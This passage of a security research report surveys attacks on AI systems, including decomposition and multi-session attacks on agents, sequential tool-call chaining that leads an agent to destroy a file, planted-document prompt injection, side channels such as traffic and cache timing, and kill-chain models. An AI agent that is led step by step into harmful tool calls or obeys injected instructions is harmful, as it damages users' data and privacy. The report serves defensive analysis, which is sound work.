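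| Membership inference | Property inference | Evaluation | 0.631 | 0.669 |

Membership inference has two starting accuracies because Liu and colleagues tested it with different attacker resources. The accuracy was 0.664 when the attacker had similar data and trained a "shadow" model to imitate the target, and 0.631 when the attacker had part of the real training data.

### Why the support helps

An attacker who wants to infer attributes has to train a classifier on example images. If the target was trained mostly on images of animals, for example, this bias affects what the classifier can learn from the target's internal representation of each image. The attacker can estimate the bias with property inference. If a proportion *p* of the training images have the attribute and the attacker's confidence in that estimate is *c*, the attacker samples images with the attribute at a rate of *c*(1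 − *p*), so an attribute that was more common in the training data appears less often in the new examples.

The jump in accuracy from 0.500 to 0.894 is larger than the typical gain. The primary attack was not working in that case. Its accuracy of 0.500 is no better than chance, and its F1 score of 0.667 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) is what a classifier gets on balanced data by always answering positive. The primary attack was also at chance in two of the other eight combinations of model and dataset. In the remaining six, where it already worked, adding property inference raised its accuracy by only 0.016 to 0.083.

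This makes the main result a borderline case. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, property inference was close to a necessary step, because attribute inference failed without it. For VGG19 on the same dataset, it raised accuracy only modestly, from 0.905 to 0.921. These baselines are also uncertain, since a later table in the paper gives the unaided attack on VGG19 an accuracy of 0.500 rather than 0.905.

Adversarial examples help membership inference because a model tends to be more robust on images from its training set, so an attacker usually has to change them more before the model misclassifies them. Liu and colleagues measured the size of this change and gave it to the membership classifier along with the model's ordinary outputs. The measurement provides information about the individual image, which the classifier needs.

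The same measurement helps property inference because the typical size of the change differs between models trained on differently balanced data. The attacker would otherwise have to train many shadow models to detect such differences. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, Liu and colleagues estimate that using the measurement improved the attack as much as training at least 300 extra shadow models would have.

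Property inference helps membership inference less. The attacker assumes that an image is more likely to be in the training set if it resembles most of the images there. Suppose 80% of the training images show animals. A picture of a dog is then somewhat more likely to be a member than a picture of a lorry, but so is every other animal picture, so the attacker can't use this to choose between two pictures of dogs. The benefit also shrinks as the property's share approaches one half, and disappears when the split is even.

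Adding a third attack made little difference. When Liu and colleagues used adversarial examples to improve the property inference that supports attribute inference, accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR10 rose from 0.894 to 0.901. They explain that the extra step made property inference more accurate overall but hardly changed its confidence, which is what attribute inference uses. They call this a "chain of composition", although it isn't a chain in MITRE's sense, because attribute inference can work without either of the other attacks.

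An attack meant to support another can also make it less effective. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments on ResNet18 models trained with differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training to limit what a model reveals about any one record. Adversarial examples still helped property inference on CelebA, but made it less accurate on CIFAR10 and Places at all three noise levels, in the worst case lowering accuracy from 0.890 to 0.610. A "supports" link between these two attacks in a catalogue would be wrong for most of these settings, so the link would need to record the conditions under which the effect was measured.

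### Why the study leaves out stealing and poisoning

Liu and colleagues exclude model stealing because it turns a black-box model, which the attacker can only query, into a white-box model, whose inner workings the attacker can see. They acknowledge that this would strengthen many attacks, but model stealing falls outside their definition of composition. In this report's terms, it can be the first step in a chain. For example, attribute inference in their study requires white-box access, and stealing the model could give the attacker something close to that.

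Liu and colleagues exclude training-time attacks, such as backdoors, because these require the attacker to interfere with training, an assumption they consider too strong for someone who attacks a finished model. This exclusion is reasonable for a first study, but it limits the attacker rather than how attacks can combine. They cite earlier work in which other researchers poisoned training data to strengthen membership inference, which is a support attack by any ordinary reading.

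The study therefore covers only pairs of attacks on a finished image classifier. Its results are good evidence that support attacks exist and that their value varies a lot, but they don't show how often real attackers use them.

### Decomposition attacks

A decomposition attack divides a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. *Magnet* (2026) describes a version in which the attacker gives each step to a new agent with no shared history, so that no agent's context contains the whole attack. The attacker then combines the results.

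*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) introduces DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents, each divided into three to nine subtasks (six on average) that are meant to look harmless. No subtask may contain both the capability the task needs and the particular details that make the task harmful. To check this, the researchers showed each subtask to three safety-filter models without its parent task or neighbouring subtasks.

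One of these steps cannot be correctly labeled either "harmful" or "harmless", because an attacker and an ordinary user can send exactly the same request. A filter that sees only the request blocks both people with the same probability. If it stops 90% of attackers at this step, it also refuses 90% of the ordinary users who ask the same thing. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) makes the same point about safeguards without memory, and concludes that a better classifier for single requests cannot solve the problem.

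Human analysts face this difficulty as well as automatic filters. An analyst who has reconstructed the whole attack can correctly mark each request as part of it. But if the analyst adds that kind of request to a taxonomy as an attack technique, the entry will also describe a great deal of normal work. Calling the request harmless would be just as misleading, because the attack would then have no harmful part. The harm comes from the combination of steps, so the label has to apply to the combination and record which steps it covers.

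### Tool calls that do harm together

Attacks on agents can do more harm because an agent's steps change things in the world. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), short for Sequential Tool Attack Chaining, studies attacks in which a user leads an agent through a series of tool calls. In its main example, the agent compresses an important document into an archive, deletes the original as a duplicate, and later deletes all archives to save space, leaving no copy of the document.

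In this example, deleting the original would have been enough to destroy the document if nobody had made an archive. The first step matters because it makes the second look safe, and the third then removes that safety. A diagram of physical effects alone would not show that the first step is meant to affect what the agent is willing to do.

Li and colleagues built 483 such cases automatically. GPT-4.1 planned a sequence of two to six tool calls, tried each call in a simulated environment and corrected any that failed. A second model, Qwen3-32B, wrote ordinary-sounding user messages to go with every call except the last. These messages and calls formed a conversation history, and GPT-4.1 then had up to three turns to persuade the agent under test to make the final call. GPT-4.1 also judged whether the attack had succeeded.

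An average of 91.2% of the attacks succeeded across eight language models. Magistral-Small had the lowest rate, 77.8%, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model's limited ability rather than its caution. Agents refused in fewer than 4% of cases. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the agents in use in late 2026.

The conversation history was synthetic, so the agent under test did not choose to take the earlier steps. The success rate therefore measures how often an agent takes the last step when it appears to have already taken the others. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker could forge such a history in practice, for example through a compromised account. They list testing with every step live as future work.

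A comparison in the same paper shows that the earlier steps helped the attack but were not necessary in most cases. On 390 of the cases, the full method succeeded 95.1% of the time. When Li and colleagues dropped the earlier steps and asked for the final goal in a single message, the attack still succeeded 72.8% of the time. The judge rated only 1% of those single messages as looking harmful. Li and colleagues also designed the last call to reveal the harm, so these are not pure decomposition attacks, in which every step would look harmless.

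Attacks succeeded much less often when Li and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with a real file system and a real web browser, and gave the attacker only descriptions of the tools. The full method succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% when the planner improvised without a prepared sequence. The test had only 32 matched tasks, but it is closer to an outsider's position than the simulations, where the attacker could see all the data in advance.

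The defences that Li and colleagues tried were mostly extra instructions to the agent. The table shows how often attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded in the simulations.

| Defence | By the first attempt | By the third attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Special marks in the user's text | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| A list of ten kinds of failure to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarise what the user has been trying to do | 79.3% | 87.0% |
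| Weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Guidelines learned from earlier attacks (ToolShield) | 68.5% | 78.1% |

The two instructions that made the agent consider the whole conversation did better than the two that didn't, which fits the argument against judging a single step on its own. But most of the improvement from weighing harms and benefits had disappeared by the third attempt. The figures come from single runs, and Li and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences.

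Li and colleagues also gave the attacking model the exact text of each defence, and the model's success rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. They think the model gave up the natural flow of the conversation for arguments that made the agent suspicious. The result mostly shows that this model used the knowledge badly, not that secrecy weakens a defence, because an attacker who knows the defence can always ignore that knowledge.

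Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026), in *ChainWatch*, divide multi-step attacks into direct sequences of permitted requests, chains that start with instructions hidden in retrieved data, and hybrids that combine a tampered tool server with injections that spread between agents. They acknowledge that these types overlap. The types differ mainly in where the attacker's instructions enter, so they don't specify how the steps depend on one another.

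Narayan and colleagues give an example of a direct sequence in which a banking agent checks a balance, lists the existing payees, adds a new payee and transfers money to it. The transfer requires the new payee, so those two steps form a chain. Checking the balance helps the attacker choose an amount but isn't strictly necessary. The example illustrates a detection system that they have designed but not yet built.

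### Attacks spread over several sessions

An attacker can also spread the steps over separate conversations, after each of which the agent usually starts afresh. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, published a benchmark for this in April, with 26 categories of attack. Each category has labels for the stages it passes through and for the operations that combine its parts. Three of these operations describe how the parts build up to the attack:

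- *accumulate*: each stage builds on the one before.
- *compose*: separate fragments form an attack only in aggregate.
- *launder*: a harmless-looking intermediate step, such as a summary, transforms the material.

Accumulate is close to a chain, and compose is close to a decomposition attack whose steps can come in any order. Laundering is a chain in which a middle step hides the connection. In Azarafrooz's example, a secret from a configuration file becomes a line in a weekly digest, and that line is later sent outside the company with a status update. The last step still depends on the first, but nothing in the update shows that it was derived from a secret.

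Azarafrooz allows a category to have more than one operation. Compose applies to 13 of the 26 categories, accumulate and launder apply to 11 each, and nine categories have two of the three. One of those nine is data theft over six sessions. The attacker finds out what data exists in the early sessions, reads a configuration file in a later one, and uses the last three to summarise it, convert it to another format and send it out. The attacker could not send the summary without first making it, but some of the early questions may only have helped the attacker find the right file.

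The parts of an attack also have to be combined somewhere, such as in the agent's long-term memory, a shared file or a database. In what Azarafrooz calls a mosaic attack, the attacker asks hundreds of harmless questions and pieces together a company's structure from the answers. The attacker does this outside the company's systems, so the company's logs will not record that step.

Real attackers have divided their work this way. Both Azarafrooz and Li et al. cite a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Azarafrooz, an AI agent carried out about 80–90% of the intrusion after the attackers convinced it, over many sessions, that it was doing authorised security testing.

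Azarafrooz tested whether detectors could find such attacks, using 26 attack scenarios (one per category) and 28 harmless ones. Half of the harmless scenarios had a pattern that looked like an attack, such as a long series of routine approvals. Each scenario had a policy stating what the agent was allowed to do, because the same request may be normal for one agent and a violation for another.

Attacks in the first version of the benchmark could be detected without any memory of earlier sessions. A model that judged each session separately found all 26 attacks, so at least one session in every scenario looked wrong on its own. Azarafrooz then had another model reword the suspicious sessions while keeping details such as file names and web addresses.

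| Detector | Attacks found, original | Attacks found, reworded | False alarms on the 14 attack-like harmless scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 |
| Reads the complete log at once | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 |
| Reads a selection of up to 50 important fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 |

After the rewording, the separate judge flagged no sessions in 12 of the attacks. (Part of Azarafrooz's text says 14, but the results table supports 12.) These 12 are the closest to true decomposition attacks, though "harmless" here only means that one particular model did not flag the sessions.

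The detector that read the complete log of every session did no better at finding the attacks than the one that judged sessions separately. Choosing the most important fragments first seemed to help, but this method is Azarafrooz's own proposal, it found only five more attacks than the detector that judged sessions separately, and all three detectors used the same Claude model. Azarafrooz describes the benchmark as too small for fine comparisons.

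In this benchmark the detector knows which sessions to consider together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* considers an attacker who spreads requests over accounts that the defender can't connect. Splitting one attacker's history may let the attack pass, while merging requests from unrelated people may make their ordinary questions look like an attack. Detection can work well when ordinary users' requests recur in recognisable groups and the attacker's requests arrive in new ones. But when ordinary users' requests also keep arriving in new groups that look like the attacker's, stronger protection always blocks more ordinary users. If the defender will accept only a low rate of false blocks, an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly succeed eventually.

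## Side channels between components and between stages

A filter that pools requests from all accounts to catch attackers who use several can reveal what other people have asked. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) shows this with a filter that protects an image classifier. The filter records every picture users submit and rejects new ones that closely resemble earlier ones, because people searching for adversarial examples tend to send many near-identical pictures. Anyone can therefore submit a picture and learn from a rejection that someone else probably submitted it first. In a test with 1,000 pictures already in the filter's record and 1,000 that weren't, the filter's responses correctly showed which group each picture belonged to in all 2,000 cases.

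The filter's rejection is a side channel, an unintended source of information about the system. The filter worked as designed, but the attacker learned something that may help with a later step.

### What counts as a side channel

A side channel is a route by which an attacker gets information that the system was not designed to give them. The attacker's goal, meaning what they want to do with that information, is separate from the route. An attacker who times a model's answers to work out how many layers it has is using a side channel. Copying the model by training a substitute on the answers themselves relies on ordinary outputs.

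In a covert channel, a program with access to a secret deliberately signals it to an accomplice through a mechanism not designed for communication. The same hardware behavior can serve as both a covert channel and a side channel, as *PAGE404* (2026) shows for Nvidia's GH200 chip, which automatically moves frequently used data closer to its graphics processor (GPU). These moves cause delays that other programs on the chip can detect. As a covert channel, the delays carried 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate. As a side channel, they let an attacker estimate how many tokens (words or parts of words) another customer's language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

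Published definitions of side channels differ in what they cover. NIST's glossary defines them by a program's non-functional characteristics, such as its running time, and by indirect effects such as power consumption. This fits a filter's rejections poorly, because rejection is the filter's function. Debenedetti and colleagues instead require that the attacker learn significantly more by probing the components around a model than a similarly capable attacker could learn from the model alone. Their definition covers filters but poorly fits an attacker who only watches network traffic without probing anything. The broader definition used here covers both cases, but it requires deciding what the designers intended.

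An analyst cannot infer the goal from the channel alone. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) computes 176 statistics from each encrypted connection to a language model, such as packet lengths and the gaps between packets. These statistics can identify which model someone is using, which is useful reconnaissance for an attack on that model. The gaps also vary with the kind of question, so the same recording can breach a user's privacy. Defenders might also use traffic analysis. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) considers it as a way for companies to find AI agents that employees run without permission, but notes that it requires trained models for each agent and provider and gives only a probable answer.

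### Leaks from the components around a model

Debenedetti and colleagues looked for side channels at four points: training data filtering, input preparation, output filtering and query filtering. Several of the leaks they found came from components that developers add to protect privacy.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated items from training data, can create a side channel. Developers use it because models memorise repeated items much more readily. Suppose an attacker can add material to a training set and wants to know whether it already contains a certain photograph. The attacker adds a copy with a wrong label. If the original is there, the deduplication program finds two matching pictures and, in one common version, deletes both. If it isn't, the mislabelled copy stays in the set and the model learns it. The attacker then queries the model to see whether it learned the wrong label.

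Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on 250 pictures from CIFAR-10. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the attack identified 98.0% of the pictures that were in the training set, compared with 6.3% for the best attack on a model trained without deduplication. When the program kept one copy of each exact duplicate, the attack found only 40.9%, because the attacker's copy was sometimes the one that survived. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication because they consider the leaks from repeated data far worse.

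Deduplication can also undermine differential privacy, which guarantees that, apart from a small allowance, adding or removing a record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Debenedetti and colleagues put 256 near-duplicates of one picture into a dataset, so that the presence of this picture determined whether many others stayed in. The standard analysis of the training step gave ε = 1, a factor of about 2.7. Their attack showed that ε for the whole system was at least 7.5, a factor of about 1,800. The analysis of training was correct, but it did not cover the earlier deduplication step, which let one record affect many others.

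Output filters leak information in a different way. Some AI systems block any output that matches their training data word for word, so a passage that such a system produces can't have been in the data. If the system doesn't complete a passage that it would otherwise almost certainly complete, the passage probably was in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with such a filter, on dated changes to a public software project. Copilot could produce the code from every tested change made after October 2021, so they concluded that its training data ended around then.

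They also simulated a filter for GPT-Neo, a family of public language models, and added 1,000 secret login keys to the filter's list. An attacker who knew only the standard opening of a key file recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries on average. The models were not trained on the keys, so the filter was the only source of the leak.

### Leaks from network traffic

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. The standard encryption for web traffic, TLS, hides the text but preserves its length:

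size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a constant. An internet provider, or anyone else who can watch the connection, sees a series of packet sizes and the gaps between them. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an early attack by Weiss and colleagues that used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and identify the topic of 53%.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether the traffic would also reveal the topic of a user's question. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 language models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted replies and trained classifiers to pick out the target topic. Each classifier's score reflected how many target conversations it found and how many of its alarms were correct. A perfect score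 was 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. For 17 of the models, the classifiers scored above 97%. (The paper's text says 98%, but its results table has only 13 models at that level.) The lowest scores, for Amazon's and Google's models and one of Microsoft's, were between 71% and 84%.

Real observers would face many more unrelated conversations. McDonald and Bar Or project that with 10,000 of them for every target conversation, an observer could still find 5–20% of the target conversations on those 17 models with no false alarms. Let *r* be the share of target conversations that the classifier finds and *f* the share of unrelated ones it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct is then

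precision = r / (r + 10,000f)

The values in their table are consistent with a test set of about 2,300 unrelated questions. One false alarm among them would have lowered the precision at *r* = 0.2 from 100% to less than 5%. The projected 100% therefore means that no false alarms occurred in a test too small to show how rare they are. McDonald and Bar Or warn that they are extrapolating and advise reading the results conservatively.

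The researchers notified providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random-length padding to each streamed piece of text. In the researchers' test on a Microsoft-hosted model, padding lowered the attack's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, because the timing still leaked information. They think the attack is probably no longer practical at that level, at least with current methods.

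Sending several tokens together worked better for most models, and injecting fake packets helped somewhat but doubled or tripled the traffic. None of the three defences removed the leak completely.

### Leaks from shared caches

Providers create another timing leak when they reuse computation between requests. As *CacheProbe* (2026) explains, a language model calculates intermediate values for every token in a prompt. If two prompts begin with the same text, the provider can store the values for that part and reuse them, so the second reply starts sooner. An attacker who shares a cache with other users can guess how someone's prompt begins, send that text, and time the first token of the reply. A fast reply suggests the guess was right, and the attacker can try to extend it.

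*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) separates the channel from the goal in these attacks. The attacker uses the cache to test whether a piece of text is present, and the goal determines how much testing is needed. Checking for one of a few likely prompts takes much less testing than reconstructing an unknown one. The paper's simulation assumes 5 milliseconds for cached text and 50 for uncached text, a gap wide enough to make the two results easy to tell apart.

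The simplest defence is to give each user a separate cache. According to *Mirage* (2026), this stops the leak between users but loses the benefit of sharing text common to many prompts. *Mirage* proposes keeping the shared cache and disguising reply times only when someone seems to be probing it. That defence depends on recognising the probing in time.

The same trade-off affects other ways of speeding up a model. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) points out that optimisations reduce computation on average but make the amount vary with the data being processed, which can reveal that data.

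### Leaks from hardware

To exploit hardware leaks, an attacker usually has to get closer to the model. In *A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues review these attacks on compound AI systems, which combine several models with databases, tools and filters. They sort the attacks by component (memory, the connections between chips, or processors), by channel (such as timing or power use) and by what the attacker obtains (the model's weights, its architecture, its training data or a user's query).

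The review describes how a hardware leak can make model extraction easier. The attacker first watches how the model uses shared hardware and works out the types and sizes of its layers. The attacker then trains several copies with that architecture on the model's answers until one is about as accurate as the original. Membership inference can use the same knowledge of the architecture, so one measurement can support both attacks. Many published attacks assume that the attacker already knows the architecture, and the review argues that a hardware leak can make that assumption realistic.

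One of its examples uses a covert channel to support a side channel. Timing measurements are noisy when the attacker doesn't know where one layer ends and the next begins. A malicious software package on the victim's machine can signal the start of each layer, which makes the timings easier to interpret.

Research published in 2026 has shifted from inferring a model's structure to inferring what people ask it. *SparLeak* (2026) attacks language models that save time by using only part of the preceding text. Which part they use depends on the content, and another program on the same GPU can detect the pattern. On average, the attack identified properties of the user's query 90.9% of the time and recovered generated tokens 87.3% of the time. The attacker has to profile the model beforehand, so these rates don't apply to attacks on unfamiliar models.

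Small differences in how a model is run can determine whether it leaks data. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes an earlier attack that reads tokens from memory shared between the CPU and the GPU. That attack requires an unusual memory setting, and the leak disappears when the whole model fits on the GPU. The paper's own attack has neither limitation because it targets a later step, in which the CPU turns the model's numerical output back into text.

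Another attack can satisfy some of the preconditions for exploiting a hardware leak. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) note in *Cascade* that an attacker with only remote access may be able to gain higher privileges through a software flaw. Those privileges can provide access to precise timers or hardware counters, which the attacker can use to measure the leak.

### Where the taxonomies put these attacks

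NIST discusses side channels under model extraction, as a third technique after calculating the weights directly and learning to imitate the model. Its main example uses electromagnetic signals to recover a simple neural network. The glossary entry for "side channel" refers only to that page. Placing side channels under model extraction suits the hardware attacks that recover an architecture. NIST adds that model extraction is often a step towards other attacks.

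The placement doesn't fit *Whisper Leak*, in which the attacker learns nothing about the model and sends it no queries. None of the attacker capabilities in NIST's glossary describes someone who only watches encrypted traffic. The glossary's definition of a privacy compromise covers training data, the model and sensitive material that the model can access, but doesn't mention the topics of users' questions.

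In ATLAS, an analyst would have to classify the same traffic recording under different tactics depending on its use. Using it to identify the model could count as reconnaissance, while using it to recover a private answer would be closer to exfiltration. These labels would be reasonable, but they would not show that one fix, such as padding the packets, affects both attacks.

The review of compound AI systems uses ATT&CK instead. It puts finding a way onto the victim's machine under Reconnaissance and Initial Access, competing for shared hardware under Privilege Escalation and Execution, and the resulting timings or power readings under Collection and Exfiltration. A single hardware timing attack is therefore split across three pairs of tactics. The review's separate table of components, channels and assets is better for finding every attack that uses a particular channel. However, the table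 marks cache-timing attacks as breaches of integrity, while the text describes them as leaking the model's architecture, which is a breach of confidentiality.

### Partial knowledge as a postcondition

A graph can include a side channel as an attack step with its own preconditions and postcondition. A hardware timing attack has a composite precondition because the attacker's program must run on the same machine as the model, share a component with it and have access to a precise enough clock.

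The postcondition is less familiar because most attack steps change something in the system, such as a file or a permission, while measuring a side channel changes only what the attacker knows. That knowledge may be incomplete or wrong, which a true-or-false condition such as "the attacker knows the architecture" can't represent.

One solution is to give the step several possible outcomes, each with its own effect on the next step. Suppose an attacker wants to find inputs that fool a company's image classifier and first uses a hardware leak to guess the model's architecture. The probabilities in this example are assumed.

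| Result of the measurement | Probability (assumed) | Chance of fooling the classifier (assumed) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct architecture | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.300 |
| Wrong architecture | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| No useful result | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.365** |

Without the measurement, the attacker would succeed with probability 0.20, so the leak raises the chance by 0.165. The measurement is a support attack, because the evasion can work without it. If the correct guess were drawn as a necessary link, the calculated probability would be 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, and closing the leak would appear to reduce the risk to zero, when it would actually reduce it only to 0.20.

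The row for a wrong guess matters when a defender adds noise instead of closing the leak. Suppose noise lowers the chance of a correct guess to 0.30 and raises the chance of a wrong one to 0.40. The attacker's total chance of success becomes 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.23, almost as good for the defender as removing the leak. This depends on the attacker still trusting the measurements. An attacker who realised they were unreliable could ignore them and return to a 0.20 chance.

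The graph can also show one piece of knowledge helping several later steps. For example, arrows could run from the guessed architecture to both evasion and membership inference. A wrong guess would hurt both attacks, so a calculation of the chance that both succeed should not treat them as independent.

For some side channels, the number of queries required is more useful to record than a probability. In the attack on GPT-Neo's filter, each recovered piece of a key let the attacker search for the next piece. A graph with a separate step for every piece would be unreadable. A single step called "recover the key", labeled with the roughly 340,000 queries it requires, would be clearer. The query count matters because a limit on queries might be enough to stop the attack.

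Published success rates can help fill in such a graph, but an analyst can't copy them directly. *SparLeak*'s 90.9% applies once the attacker has profiled the model and is running a program on the same GPU. The analyst would still have to estimate how likely an attacker is to get that far, which the study doesn't measure.

### Channels that nobody has found yet

One objection is that defenders cannot diagram a side channel that nobody knows about. Before researchers studied deduplication as a source of leaks, a defender would probably have shown it only as a protection. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that nobody has yet systematically studied how several features of language models might leak information inside secure enclaves, the protected areas of a processor meant to keep data private even from the machine's operator.

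The objection is correct, but it applies equally to a list of categories. The graph has the added risk of producing a number that looks exact. If the modelled routes give an attacker a 36.5% chance of success, and the other figures are right, an undiscovered route can only raise that chance, so 36.5% is better read as a minimum.

Defenders can also look for places where a side channel could exist. Debenedetti and colleagues trace the leaks they found to components that make the treatment of one person's data depend on another's. Shared caches and GPUs create similar dependencies. A defender could mark every component on a system diagram that handles a secret and whose behaviour outsiders can observe. These would appear in the graph as possible routes, with no probability attached until someone tests them.

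This method would have flagged the query filter, the deduplication program and the shared cache. It would also flag much of any ordinary cloud service, because customers share nearly everything there, and most of the flagged routes might leak nothing useful.

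## Kill chains for attacks on AI systems

Information from a side channel usually matters because of what the attacker does next. The simplest way to record how an attack progresses is a kill chain, a list of named stages that analysts expect an attack to pass through, usually in order.

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), written at the American defence company Lockheed Martin, introduced the best-known kill chain. The term comes from American military targeting, which has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The military calls this a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. In the Lockheed Martin version, defenders try to break the chain before the attacker can complete it.

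Hutchins and colleagues had in mind break-ins in which a well-funded group gets a malicious file to an employee, installs software on the employee's computer and controls it remotely. The table compares their seven stages with the planted-document attack on the company assistant.

| Stage | What the attacker does | In the planted-document attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and chooses targets | Learns that outsiders can add to the document store |
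| Weaponisation | Packs an exploit and remote-access software into a file | Writes a document with a hidden instruction |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the target by email, website or USB stick | Adds the document to the store |
| Exploitation | Gets the hidden code to run | The assistant follows the instruction |
| Installation | Puts a backdoor on the computer to keep access | No equivalent |
| Command and control | Operates the computer through an outside server | No equivalent |
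| Actions on objectives | Steals or alters data, or moves to other computers | The assistant emails private files to the attacker |

Hutchins and colleagues use a matrix to list defences that could detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy an attack at each stage, though the "destroy" column is empty. At the exploitation stage, for example, monitoring software can detect an exploit, a patch can deny it, and memory protection can disrupt it once it starts. A company can use the matrix to find stages where it has no defence.

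### Does breaking one link stop the attack?

Hutchins and colleagues argue that an attacker must complete every stage, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". The conclusion follows if success requires all seven stages, s₁ through s₇, because blocking any one of them would then prevent success.

The planted-document attack doesn't meet this condition. It installs no software on anyone's computer, and the attacker needs no remote control because the document already contains the whole instruction. One defence in the matrix, a firewall rule that blocks connections to an attacker's control server, would not stop this attack because the assistant sends the files through the company's own email.

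Treating optional stages as necessary can make a company look much safer than it is. Suppose its defences have a 30% chance of stopping an attacker at each stage, independently of the other stages. An attacker who needs all seven stages gets through with probability 0.7⁷, or about 8%. One who needs only three gets through with probability 0.7³, or about 34%.

The claim holds in a narrower form. Blocking a stage stops an attack if the attack needs that stage and the attacker has no other way to get the same result. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate why the attacker's alternatives matter. In December, the defenders block an attack at delivery and discover a previously unknown exploit. In March, the attacker reuses the exploit but changes the packaging and delivery, which makes the December defences useless. Another defence stops the March attempt, and by June the defenders have protection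 from weaponisation to command and control.

Hutchins and colleagues therefore recommend defences at as many stages as possible. Their better argument is that attackers reuse tools and servers to save money, so each failed attempt gives defenders something to look for, and an attacker who wants to avoid detection next time has to change more of the operation. This argument doesn't require every stage to be necessary.

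They also use the assumption in reverse, to reconstruct attacks. An analyst who detects an intrusion at a late stage can assume that the earlier stages succeeded and look for evidence of them. This is good advice for the break-ins they studied, but an analyst who applied it to the planted-document attack might spend days searching the employee's computer for a backdoor that was never there.

Later kill chains relaxed the assumption that stages follow a fixed order. According to Microsoft, Paul Pols developed the Unified Kill Chain in 2017 with the security company Fox-IT and Leiden University, combining the Lockheed Martin model with ATT&CK into 18 stages. An attacker may skip or repeat stages, but Wilkens, Ortmann and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multi-Stage Attack Detection via Kill Chain State Machines* that some of the order is fixed. For example, malware has to arrive before anyone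 can control it remotely.

Wilkens and colleagues redrew the 18 stages as a state machine, a diagram of the situations an attack can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. From the state "Infected", the attacker can spread to more computers and return to the same state, enter a new part of the network, or pursue the goal directly. Another arrow leads from the goal back to "Infected", because attackers often stay after achieving their goal. The diagram is no longer a chain, and its loops let it describe attacks that a fixed list of stages can't.

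### NVIDIA's AI kill chain

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* adapts the idea to attacks on AI applications. It has five stages:

- *Recon*: the attacker finds out how data reaches the model and what tools, memory and safeguards the application has.
- *Poison*: the attacker puts malicious input where the model will process it.
- *Hijack*: the model processes the input, and its output now serves the attacker.
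- *Persist*: the malicious input survives in the conversation history, the application's memory or a shared database.
- *Impact*: the output causes something to happen outside the model, such as a payment or a data leak.

NVIDIA adds a loop called iterate/pivot, mainly for agents. After hijacking an agent, the attacker can use it to poison more data, rewrite its goals, or make it fetch new instructions each time it runs.

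NVIDIA's worked example is close to the planted-document attack. The application answers questions from a database that includes posts from a public developer forum. The attacker learns this, writes a post with a hidden instruction, and waits for the application to collect it. When another user asks about the same topic, the application retrieves the post along with internal documents. The model encodes the documents into its answer, and the user's browser sends them to the attacker when it displays the answer.

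The attacker does nothing extra to persist in this example, because the poisoned post stays in the database after the first theft. The post was also there before the hijack, so "persist" describes a property of the post rather than a fourth step. Removing the post after the first theft would only prevent later ones, so NVIDIA's suggestions for this stage, such as logging which sources the application used, are meant to limit the damage and find the post.

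The company could try to stop the first theft at other stages by filtering forum posts before storing them, processing public posts separately from internal documents, or removing web addresses from the model's answers. NVIDIA doesn't report testing how well any of these measures work.

### The promptware kill chain

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that "prompt injection" has become too broad a term because it covers both a trick that makes a chatbot say something silly and an attack that spreads between email accounts. They use "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware by exploiting an application's language model. The February 2026 version of their paper divides promptware attacks into seven stages and applies the stages to 36 studies and incidents.

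| Stage | What happens | Cases (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | A malicious instruction enters the model's context through prompt injection | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model past its safety training or the developer's restrictions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The injected prompt makes the model examine the files, tools and other agents it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instruction survives to affect later interactions | 17 |
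| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications, users or devices | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data or money | 36 |

The counts in the last column come from adding up the entries in the paper's table of cases.

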